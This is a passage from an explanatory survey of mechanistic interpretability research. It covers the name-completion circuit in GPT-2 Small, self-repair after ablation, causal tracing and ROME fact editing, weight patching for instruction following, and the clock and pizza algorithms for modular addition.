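Buck Shlegeris, who worked on the project, later described its main contribution as negative results. One concerned induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. In a two-layer model, a simple account of these heads recovered only 35% of the loss, and the researchers had to amend it several times to reach 86%. Shlegeris doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a model that isn't a toy, and the group stopped working on interpretability a few months after the project. Another researcher replied that people had used causal scrubbing on toy models with some success, and that an earlier explanation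 of modular arithmetic had held up quite well.

### Completing a sentence with the right name

GPT-2 Small learned from ordinary text rather than from a made-up task. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tried to explain why it completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their proposed algorithm finds the names, discards any that appears twice and outputs the remaining one.

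They measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other one. This difference averaged 3.56 over many such sentences, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

"Interpretability in the Wild" used path patching to find the heads involved in name completion. This method takes a head's output from a sentence with three unrelated names and puts it into the original run, but lets it act only along the direct path to a chosen destination. The search started with heads that affect the logits directly, then moved to heads that affect those, and continued back towards the input. It found a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups.

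| Group | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Record at each position which token came before |
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", find the first one and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | Do the same by another route, using the previous-token heads' records |
| S-inhibition heads | Bring this information to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John", the subject |
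| Name movers | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | Attend to a name and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | Raise the logit of "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

Separate experiments support several of these descriptions. To test whether the three name movers copy names in general, the researchers passed a name's vector directly through each head's value and output matrices. The same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

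Another experiment altered what the duplicate-token and induction heads pass on. Changing the position of the first "John" had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads themselves, while changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8%. So these heads mostly pass on where the repeated name first appeared, rather than which name it was.

If GPT-2 Small finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when "Mary" is repeated too. When the researchers inserted a sentence about Mary before the last sentence, the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence was about John, the rate was only 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such passages without knowing the circuit.

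### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the whole model. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when the activity of every head outside the circuit is replaced by an average value. Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways.

The circuit is faithful if F(C) is close to F(M). The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference.

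The circuit is complete if it also responds to damage as the model does. For any set K of its heads, removing K from the circuit and from the model should leave them close:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small

Suppose a model has two identical routes to the answer, and either is enough. A circuit with only one of them is faithful. But if we remove that route from both the circuit and the model, the circuit can no longer produce the answer, while the model still produces it through the other route.

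The circuit is minimal if every head in it affects the score, at least after the researchers have removed some of the others. All 26 heads did, though some changed it by only about 1% of the original score.

Completeness was the hardest test. The gaps between the circuit and the model were small when the researchers removed either random sets of heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the sets that produced the largest gaps, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original 3.56. The worst sets usually mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation.

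The researchers also tested a smaller circuit, without the backup or negative name movers. Its score was only 0.1 from the model's, so it beats the fuller circuit on faithfulness. This may be because its errors cancel, since the negative name movers push the right answer down and leaving them out could compensate for leaving out heads that help. The smaller circuit did much worse on completeness for random sets and whole groups of heads, but the search for the worst sets found about equally large gaps in both circuits.

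All of these figures are for attention heads in a model whose MLP layers still work. Wang and colleagues left those layers out of the circuit and didn't explain what they do. Removing any single MLP layer other than the first did little harm, but removing all of them at once left the model unable to do the task.

### Why an important part can look unimportant

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers when they removed all three name movers to check that they hadn't missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5% because eight other heads made up for the loss. Four of them had already behaved much like name movers before the removal. The other four had not, including one that had mostly attended to the first "John" and copied it.

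They guessed that GPT-2 Small learned this from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they replace the layer's output and let later layers respond. On 1,209 prompts about facts, the direct effect was usually larger. This was unexpected because removing a layer should also harm the later layers that use its output, which would make the total effect at least as large.

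Later layers compensated for the removed ones. In one example, after the researchers removed attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more than usual. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less when the attention layer supporting that answer was gone. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, these two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ranking layers by ablation will therefore underrate the middle ones.

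Ablating part of a network can leave the output unchanged for two different reasons. Suppose the output is x + f, where x normally equals the input, and a researcher sets x to 0. In a network with a backup, f is normally 0 but takes the value of the input when x is missing, so for the input 5, the output is 5 both before and after the ablation. In a network that erases x, f is always −x, so the output is 0 both before and after. The total effect of x is zero in both networks, even though x normally supplies the whole answer in the first and never affects the output in the second.

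In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested whether models compensate for the removal of a single head, using general text and several model families. They measured this compensation, or self-repair, as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but it was partial and varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

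Some of this repair involves no other head or MLP layer. Before unembedding, the model rescales the residual stream by dividing it by a factor S that grows with its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller factor S′, which enlarges everything that is left. When nothing else responds, the logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

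If the original logit is 15, the head adds 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The rescaling makes up for more than half of the head's lost contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that it may account for about 30% of self-repair.

Layers can also counteract each other in an intact network. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers write to the residual stream in seven families of open models. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to write a vector that partly opposed the previous layer's. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the network. When the researchers changed how strongly one layer wrote, the next layer's correction changed to match.

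This suggests that some of the apparent repair is a correction that stops when there is nothing left to correct. It doesn't explain the backup name movers, since Patrawala and colleagues didn't find the pattern in GPT-2.

### Zero, the average, or a value from another input

The rescaling also depends on what replaces the removed output. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia-160M, a small open language model, on the tokens where it helped most. The stream shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on another text, on 99% when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zeros. For another head, replacing the output with zeros could raise the right answer's logit when the head had been supporting that answer.

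A small example shows how far the methods can disagree. Suppose part of a network outputs a, which is 4 or 6 at random, and the network's answer is b × |a − 5|. Since |a − 5| is always 1, the answer is always b, and the part's output carries no information about it.

| What replaces a | The network's answer |
|---|---|
| Zero | 5b |
| Its average, 5 | 0 |
| Its value on another input, 4 or 6 | b |

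Only the last method shows that the part's information is irrelevant, which is why Redwood Research prefers it. But the method is noisy. When McGrath and colleagues used replacements from 15 other prompts, the results varied a lot from prompt to prompt.

Wang and colleagues removed a head by replacing its activity with an average over sentences with three different names. In the original sentences one name always appears twice, so an average over those would have preserved the information that a name was repeated, and replacing a head's activity would have removed less information. The 87% faithfulness score therefore depends on both the circuit and the method used to remove everything else.

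### Several circuits for one behaviour

Wang and colleagues had two circuits that could each do most of the task. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) reports that removing 20% of the connections from two published circuits hardly affected how well they approximated the model. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found several circuits, as well as several algorithms, that each fit the same small network.

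Interventions can sometimes help to choose between subcircuits that give the same outputs. In an experiment with a toy network, two subcircuits matched the whole network's outputs, even on noisy and unusual inputs. The experimenters then changed values inside and outside each subcircuit. A change inside should affect the subcircuit and the whole network in the same way, and a change outside should not affect the network's output.

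| Where the change was | Ordinary values | Extreme values |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the subcircuit | One of the two matches the network slightly better | Most subcircuits pass |
| Outside the subcircuit | Both pass | Every subcircuit fails |

Only ordinary values inside the subcircuits distinguished the two, and only slightly. Extreme values probably did not help distinguish them because the neurons' outputs level off, so most subcircuits respond to them in the same way.

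The failures that occur when the parts outside the subcircuit are given extreme values are harder to interpret. The experimenters took them as a sign that the excluded parts still influence the behaviour, which would mean the subcircuit's boundary was drawn in the wrong place. But no normal input produces such values, so the failures may not reflect ordinary use. The experimenters favoured the subcircuit that matched slightly better, but weren't convinced it was the right one.

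## Where a signal appears and where it is stored: facts and instruction following

Replacing an attention head's output can show that a model relies on it, but the head may only be passing on information that other weights produced. Each activation depends on many weights in earlier layers, so finding a fact in an activation doesn't show which matrix supplied it.

### Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL

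Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model on the same prompt three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save every activation.
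2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the token vectors of "The Space Needle", and the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved activation, at one layer and one token, and let the rest of the computation run.

The effect of an activation h is the probability that it brings back:

effect of h = P("Seattle" with noise and h restored) − P("Seattle" with noise)

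This is activation patching used as a test of sufficiency.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Restoring the stream in the last layers, at the last token of the prompt, also had a strong effect, as expected so close to the output. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs brought back up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs brought back only 1.6.

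The researchers then restored the stream at the subject's last token but held the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring the stream at the lowest layers no longer helped, though restoring it at higher layers still did. Freezing the attention outputs instead did not have a similar effect. So the MLPs in between seem to turn the subject's name into something that later layers depend on.

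Meng and colleagues propose that the middle MLP layers retrieve a subject's properties when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention in later layers copies those properties to the end of the prompt. They also conjecture that any of the middle layers could store any given fact.

### Writing a new fact into one matrix

Causal tracing changes only activations, so Meng and colleagues tested the claim about storage by editing weights. Their method, rank-one model editing (ROME), treats an MLP layer's second matrix, W, as a lookup table. The neurons' activations form a key k, and the layer's output, Wk, is the value stored under that key.

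To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME needs a key k₀ for the subject and a new value v₀. The key is the average of the neurons' values at the end of "Space Needle" after 50 short random texts. For the value, an optimiser searches for an MLP output that makes the model predict "Paris" without much changing how it completes "Space Needle is a". ROME then replaces W with

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k₀)ᵀ, where Λ = (v₀ − Wk₀) / ((C⁻¹k₀)ᵀk₀)

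The matrix C records which keys are common in ordinary text, estimated from Wikipedia. The formula is easier to understand from what it does to the output for an arbitrary key k, which changes by

(v₀ − Wk₀) × s(k), where s(k) = (C⁻¹k₀)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k₀)ᵀk₀)

The edit has rank one because it moves every output in the same direction, from the old value for the Space Needle towards the new one. The factor s(k) sets how far each output moves. For the Space Needle's own key, k₀, this factor is 1, so the layer outputs exactly v₀.

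C reduces the edit's effect on the keys that the model uses most. Suppose each key has two numbers, the Space Needle's key is (1, 0), and the sample contains (1, 1) four times and (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each. Without C, the edit would change the output for (1, 1) by the full amount, because its first number is also 1. With C, s is 0.2 for (1, 1) and −0.8 for (0, 1). The output for the rare key (0, 1) changes more than it would without C, but the total squared change over the other five keys falls from 4 to 0.8 times the squared size of the edit.

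Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements from CounterFact, a dataset they built. The table gives the percentage of cases in GPT-2 XL.

| Model | New answer beats the true one | Same, on rephrased prompts | Similar subjects keep their true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| After ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

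The edits also affected longer texts. After an edit that made medicine Pierre Curie's field, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. Its description of the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer did not change. But the edits work in only one direction. A model edited to place the Space Needle in another city still names the tower as Seattle's iconic landmark until that fact is edited separately.

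ROME worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers. Edits at the 18th layer carried over best to rephrased prompts. Causal tracing had also pointed to the middle layers, so Meng and colleagues concluded that the MLPs there store the facts.

### Whether tracing predicts where an edit works

That comparison used averages over many facts. Tracing and editing could both peak in the middle layers on average even if the tracing result for a particular fact didn't help predict the best layer to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) therefore compared them fact by fact, on 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J recalled correctly. If an edit works by overwriting the stored fact, ROME at layer 6 should work best on the facts that tracing locates around layer 6.

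They measured an edit's success as a share of the largest possible gain in the new answer's probability:

success = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

An edit that raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.91 scores 0.81 / 0.90, or 0.9. At layer 6, the correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13, and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

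These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same weak relation when they used other editing methods, a second dataset or GPT-2 XL, and when they scored the edits on rephrased prompts and similar subjects.

They also tried other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Tracing was most useful when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, a task that closely resembles causal tracing. Even then, the tracing effect explained only about 3% more of the variation, and ignoring it and always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better.

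Hase and colleagues think editing one layer can override what other layers contribute. They state their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Suppose layer 15 adds 4 to the logit of "Seattle" and layer 6 contributes nothing to the answer. If an edit makes layer 6 add 10 to the logit of "Paris", the model will answer "Paris", although layer 6 never stored the location.

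A successful edit therefore shows that changing a matrix can change the answer, but it does not show that the matrix stored the original fact. This fits Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle layer could store any fact, but it makes the edits much weaker evidence for a particular location than they seemed. Hase and colleagues still consider causal tracing informative about which activations carry a fact. Their experiments covered only short English prompts and models no larger than GPT-J.

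### Edits that work in many places

Weight edits also call for caution because they can succeed through a route that the unedited model doesn't use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described patches that work through such a dormant route. Their paper *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* shows mathematically that whenever patching one direction of an MLP layer's neurons changes a fact, some rank-one edit to the layer's second matrix changes the layer's output at that token in the same way.

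*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) examines an earlier method for making the answers of Alpaca, the model from the price experiment, more truthful. The method used probes to pick 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, then added a vector to each head's output. It worked much worse on randomly chosen heads, which seemed to confirm that the 16 were special.

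However, the method built its vectors from the same activations that the probes had used to choose the heads. Wang and Veitch replaced these vectors with the best edit they could find by training on a given set of heads. For the 16 chosen heads, this edit worked about as well as fine-tuning the attention output matrices in every layer, and it often worked just as well for 16 random heads. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that were each enough on their own, though none of the five had scored well with the probes.

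The trained edits were not fully local, because each one wrote only through the chosen heads but its strength could depend on the output of every head in the layer. The chosen heads also kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions. Still, the experiment shows that a good result at one location means little without the best result at other locations for comparison.

*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that causal tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's link with Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. If the same weights store the fact regardless of wording, at most one of these layers can be the only place that stores it.

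*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares tracing with editing in two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. Across layers, their results had a correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working well in later layers even though the tracing effect had already fallen. This resembles the comparison of averages by Meng and colleagues, so even the correlation of 0.98 doesn't show that tracing can locate an individual fact.

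### Swapping in the weights that learned a fact

Researchers can look for stored facts more directly if they have copies of the model from before and after it learned them, because the weights that changed must account for the difference. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four language models on 1,000 facts about which actors star together in made-up films. They then ran the original model, but used the fine-tuned weights at chosen token positions.

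Unlike activation patching, weight grafting leaves the residual stream as it is and changes only the next computation. This lets a researcher test whether that computation adds the fact or just passes it on.

Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's performance, while using them everywhere else recovered almost none. In some cases, one of the two places was enough. The model could attach the new fact to the actor's name while processing the name, or retrieve the fact just before answering.

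To see which weights retrieve the fact at the end, Nief and colleagues also trained a model on similar sentences that didn't include the tested facts. Retrieval still worked with attention weights from this model, but the feed-forward weights in the last layers had to come from the model that had learned the facts. Attention therefore helps retrieve the fact but doesn't store it, so an ablation that blocked attention could wrongly suggest that the fact is stored there. These results concern facts learned in fine-tuning, which a model may store differently from those it learned in its original training.

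### Weight Patching

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, study a broader ability, following instructions. They take pairs of models, each a base model and a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, and copy the weights of one attention head or one MLP neuron at a time from the tuned version into the base model.

A small example shows why copying weights and copying activations can give different results. Suppose a network multiplies its input x by a first weight, then multiplies the result by a second weight. In the base version the weights are 0 and 3, and fine-tuning changes only the first weight, to 1.

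| What is copied from the tuned network into the base network | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The value after the first multiplication | 3x |
| The value after the second multiplication | 3x |
| The first weight | 3x |
| The second weight | 0 |

Both activations restore the tuned network's output, because both carry the signal. Only the first weight does, because fine-tuning made its change there.

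Sun and colleagues first need a measure of whether a language model has registered an instruction. They run the tuned model on prompts with an instruction, such as to answer in capital letters, and on the same prompts without it. The average difference between the residual streams at a chosen layer and token gives a direction v. They choose the layer where adding v to the base model is most effective at making it follow the instruction.

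Let F(M, x) be the similarity between model M's stream on prompt x and the direction v. The score of a head or neuron c is the share of the gap between the two models that its weights restore:

E(c) = average over x of [F(base with c's tuned weights, x) − F(base, x)] / [F(tuned, x) − F(base, x)]

If the similarity is 0.2 in the base model, 0.7 in the tuned model and 0.3 after copying one neuron, this closes 0.1 of the 0.5 gap, or 20%.

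Sun and colleagues copy all of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. For an attention head, they copy only the query and output matrices, because in many recent models several heads share key and value matrices.

The main experiments used base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B, open models from Meta. The six instructions came from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas or adding a title. For the other IFEval instructions, the direction v was too weak to use.

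### Shallow neurons and middle-layer heads

Sun and colleagues also copied activations from the tuned model into the base model on the same prompt and scored them the same way. In Llama-3.2-3B, when the instruction was to use capital letters, copying activations mostly picked out heads in the middle layers and the neurons around them, whereas copying weights mostly picked out neurons in early layers. The two lists had little in common.

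Removing a few of the heads that ranked highest by activation sharply reduced the tuned model's success at the task, but copying those heads' weights into the base model restored little of it. Removing the early neurons that ranked highest by weight reduced success more, and copying their weights restored more. Sun and colleagues conclude that early neurons produce the instruction signal, heads in the middle layers gather it and pass it on, and later neurons turn it into output.

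They also traced the important heads back to the neurons that supply them. For the 20 heads that ranked highest by activation, the traced neurons overlapped with those found by weight patching by an average of 34% to 37%, depending on the model. This fits the proposed sequence, but the two lists aren't independent, since both methods use the difference between the tuned and base weights.

Weight patching may also account for part of the contrast between neurons and heads, because it leaves each head's value matrix unchanged. That matrix helps determine what information the head moves. If fine-tuning stored part of the instruction signal there, the head's score would be too low.

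### A faster approximation

Testing every neuron takes too long in a large model, so Sun and colleagues also estimate the scores from gradients. The gradient ∂F/∂w says how quickly the signal changes when a weight w changes slightly. They multiply it by the difference between the tuned and base values of w, add up the products for all the weights of a head or neuron, and divide by the gap:

E(c) ≈ average over x of [sum over w in c of (w_tuned − w_base) × ∂F/∂w] / [F(tuned, x) − F(base, x)]

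The table shows how many of the highest-scoring heads and neurons the exact and approximate methods share, and how long each method takes to score the neurons.

| Model | Top 20 heads | Top 1,000 neurons | Exact method | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66% | 80% | 25 hours | 6 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 53% | 5.6 days | 5 seconds |
| Llama-2-13B | 66% | 49% | 20 days | 28 seconds |

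In the largest model, the approximation misses about half of the neurons that the exact method ranks highest. Sun and colleagues use it only to find candidates, which they then test exactly. These tests can remove false candidates, but they can't recover neurons that the approximation missed.

### Using the scores to merge models

If the scores identify the weights that matter for a skill, they should help to combine models with different skills. Sun and colleagues tested this by merging three versions of Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned for instructions, mathematics and code. For each head and neuron, they gave more influence to the version in which it had scored higher. They compared their method with six other merging methods on six benchmarks, including IFEval.

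| Specialists merged | Weight-patching scores | Best other method | Weight-patching scores, without IFEval | Best other method, without IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and instructions | 37.8 | 34.5 | 34.5 | 34.8 |
| Instructions and mathematics | 37.7 | 36.7 | 37.6 | 37.9 |
| All three | 37.8 | 37.0 | 36.9 | 38.1 |
| Code and mathematics | 33.2 | 33.7 | 34.9 | 35.7 |

The method had the best average for three of the four combinations, but another method always does better when IFEval is left out. The experiments on heads and neurons also used instructions from IFEval, so the merging result is a narrower check than the averages suggest.

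The merged model for code and instructions scored 54.0 on IFEval, while the instruction specialist scored 35.5. Preserving the specialist's weights can't fully explain this improvement. The neuron scores seem useful for merging, but this result doesn't show that the signal originates in the highest-scoring neurons.

### What the comparison between two models leaves out

Weight patching can find only what differs between the two models. In the small example, the second weight is 3 in both versions and scores zero, yet the output would be zero without it. Similarly, early neurons may score highest because fine-tuning changed how they respond to an instruction, while the base model already had most of what it needed to write in capitals. The method also needs closely related models, since matrices from unrelated ones don't share a coordinate system and can't simply be exchanged.

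The scores also depend on v. A neuron can restore similarity to v without making the model follow the instruction, or help the model follow it in a way that v doesn't capture. Sun and colleagues partly checked this by copying the top 5% of heads and neurons into the base models and measuring performance. This restored a substantial part of the tuned models' ability, and more than copying the same share chosen by activation.

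Testing one head or neuron at a time misses changes that only work together. Suppose the two weights in the small example were both 0 before fine-tuning and became 1 and 3. Copying either one alone still gives 0, while copying both gives 3x. The gradient approximation also gives zero for each weight, because slightly changing one has no effect while the other is 0. Something like this may happen in Llama-3.2-3B, where removing a fairly small group of early neurons made performance collapse, although no single neuron in the group accounted for the behaviour.

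## Reading an algorithm from the weights: addition on a clock face

Weight patching needs two versions of a model. A researcher with only one has to work out what its matrices do from the numbers in them. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) made one of the most complete attempts at this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, and they claim to have fully reverse-engineered its algorithm.

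Modular addition wraps around, as the hours do on a clock. Here, 113 is subtracted from any sum of 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Each number is a single token, so there is no carrying, as there was in the three-digit sums. The network reads two numbers and an equals sign, then outputs a logit for each of the 113 possible answers. It has four attention heads and 512 neurons.

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right but failed on the rest. It needed about 10,000 passes through the training data (epochs) to get nearly all the others right. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. To explain it, Nanda and colleagues had to find out what method the network had learned.

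### One frequency on a twelve-hour clock

The proposed algorithm turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and favours the answer whose angle matches. For inputs a and b, a modulus P and a whole number k called the frequency, let w = 2πk/P.

1. The embedding matrix, which holds the vector for each token, turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. Each number is now a point on a circle.
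2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two points:
 cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
 sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. For each possible answer c, the output matrices compute a score:
 cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)
4. The network adds up the scores for several frequencies.

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b, because the remaining angle is then zero.

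On a twelve-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees. To add 9 and 7, the network starts with the angles 270° and 210°. Their cosines are 0 and −0.87, and their sines are −1 and −0.5. Step 2 gives a cosine of 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × (−0.5) = −0.5 and a sine of (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 120°, or four o'clock, which is correct because 9 + 7 = 16 wraps round to 4.

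The answers 3 and 5 are only 30° from the right one, so they score 0.87, nearly as much as the right answer. A second frequency, k = 5, helps to separate them. Each hour is then 150°, so neighbouring hours are far apart.

| Hours from the right answer | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
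| 5 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer's lead grows from 0.13 to 1. The real network needs several frequencies for the same reason. At frequency 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.990.

### Waves in the matrices

If the network uses this algorithm, its weights should contain waves. A Fourier transform splits a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies, and a modulus of 113 allows 56 distinct frequencies. Nanda and colleagues applied the transform to the embedding matrix and found only six frequencies with substantial strength. Later parts of the network use five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

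At the other end of the network, they multiplied the MLP's second matrix by the unembedding matrix. The product determines how each neuron affects each answer, and many pairs of matrices have the same product. Ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce the product with an error of less than 0.55% of its overall size.

The algorithm also predicts a pattern in the activations. For each of the ten waves, the output matrix takes a weighted sum of the neurons, which should be proportional to cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)). This prediction accounts for 93% to 98% of the variance in the ten sums. Single neurons are less regular. Nanda and colleagues fitted each one with a formula made of sines and cosines at one frequency and their products, and it explained more than 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons.

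Step 2 requires multiplication, which attention can do because a head's output is a share multiplied by a value. In this network, the share a head gives the first number is close to one half plus a wave in *a* minus the same wave in *b*. Two of the heads multiply this share by values at the same frequency, which yields the products for two of the five frequencies. The other two heads seem only to strengthen the original waves. The MLP therefore has to produce the remaining products, and Nanda and colleagues don't explain how its neurons do that.

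### Removing the waves, or everything else

The researchers also intervened on the network, because a good fit doesn't show that the network uses what the formula describes. Assigning equal probability to all 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with their fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten sums of neurons that the output matrix reads | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
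| Remove those ten sums | 5.27 |
| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the logits | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. But because an edit to the logits comes after the computation has finished, it shows which part of the output contains the answer and shows little about how the weights produced it. The edits to the neurons are better evidence of how the weights work. Keeping or removing the ten sums is also equivalent to editing the MLP's second matrix, since that matrix multiplies the neurons' activations next.

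Two of the changes lower the loss, so the simplified network does slightly better than the real one. That makes sense if the removed parts are mostly leftovers from memorisation. It also means the explanation does not match the network exactly. The differences are tiny, and the network is already almost perfect.

Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on four networks trained from other random starting points. Each used its own three or four frequencies. Removing those frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing everything else cut the loss to less than a third of its normal value.

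The five frequencies also helped explain the delay in training. Between about epoch 1,400 and epoch 9,400, removing them from the logits raised the loss on the training sums more and more, although the network's ordinary loss hardly changed. The new method was therefore forming gradually, long before the network did well on new sums.

A network's weights can contain waves even when it can't add. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes networks without attention whose input weights are closer to square waves than smooth ones. After training with many wrong labels, some of these networks got only 0.40% of sums right, but an idealised network built from the timing of their waves got 95.8% right. Someone who looked only at the weights might have concluded that the original networks could add.

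Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, find a gap in how Nanda and colleagues tested the original network. Nanda and colleagues compared or replaced its parts separately. They didn't run the algorithm's steps in sequence and compare each intermediate result with the network's, so they couldn't tell whether small errors in early steps grow in later ones.

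### The clock and the pizza

The rest of a network can use circles in the embedding matrix in more than one way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had attention fixed to weight both numbers equally. Both learned the task and placed the numbers on circles.

The network with ordinary attention follows the algorithm above, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock. The other can't use attention to multiply, so it averages the two points. On the twelve-hour clock, 9 and 7 add up to 4. They lie at 270° and 210°, and their midpoint lies inside the circle at 240°. The numbers 3 and 1 also add up to 4, and their midpoint lies on the opposite side, at 60°. The midpoint of every pair that adds up to 4 falls on the line through these two midpoints. Each answer therefore corresponds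 to two opposite slices of the disc, so the algorithm is called the pizza.

Doubling the angle brings the two slices together, since 2 × 240° and 2 × 60° both give 120°, the angle for 4. The doubling needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from the network's neurons because each neuron outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

A midpoint near the centre has no clear direction, and this weakens the score:

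pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor depends on how far apart the two inputs are. All four of these pairs have the answer 4.

| Inputs | Clock score for 4 | Pizza score for 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 and 7 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 10 and 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 11 and 5 | 1 | 0 |

Zhong and colleagues measured how much the correct answer's logit depends on the difference between the inputs. They divided the logit's average spread among pairs with the same difference by its spread over all pairs. A value near 0 means that the difference largely determines the logit. The value was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention.

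They also compared the effects of slightly changing each number's vector. If the network averages the vectors first, changing either one has the same effect. If it multiplies them, the effect of changing one depends on the other. On a scale where 100% means identical effects, the mean score was 99% for the network with fixed attention and 33% for the other.

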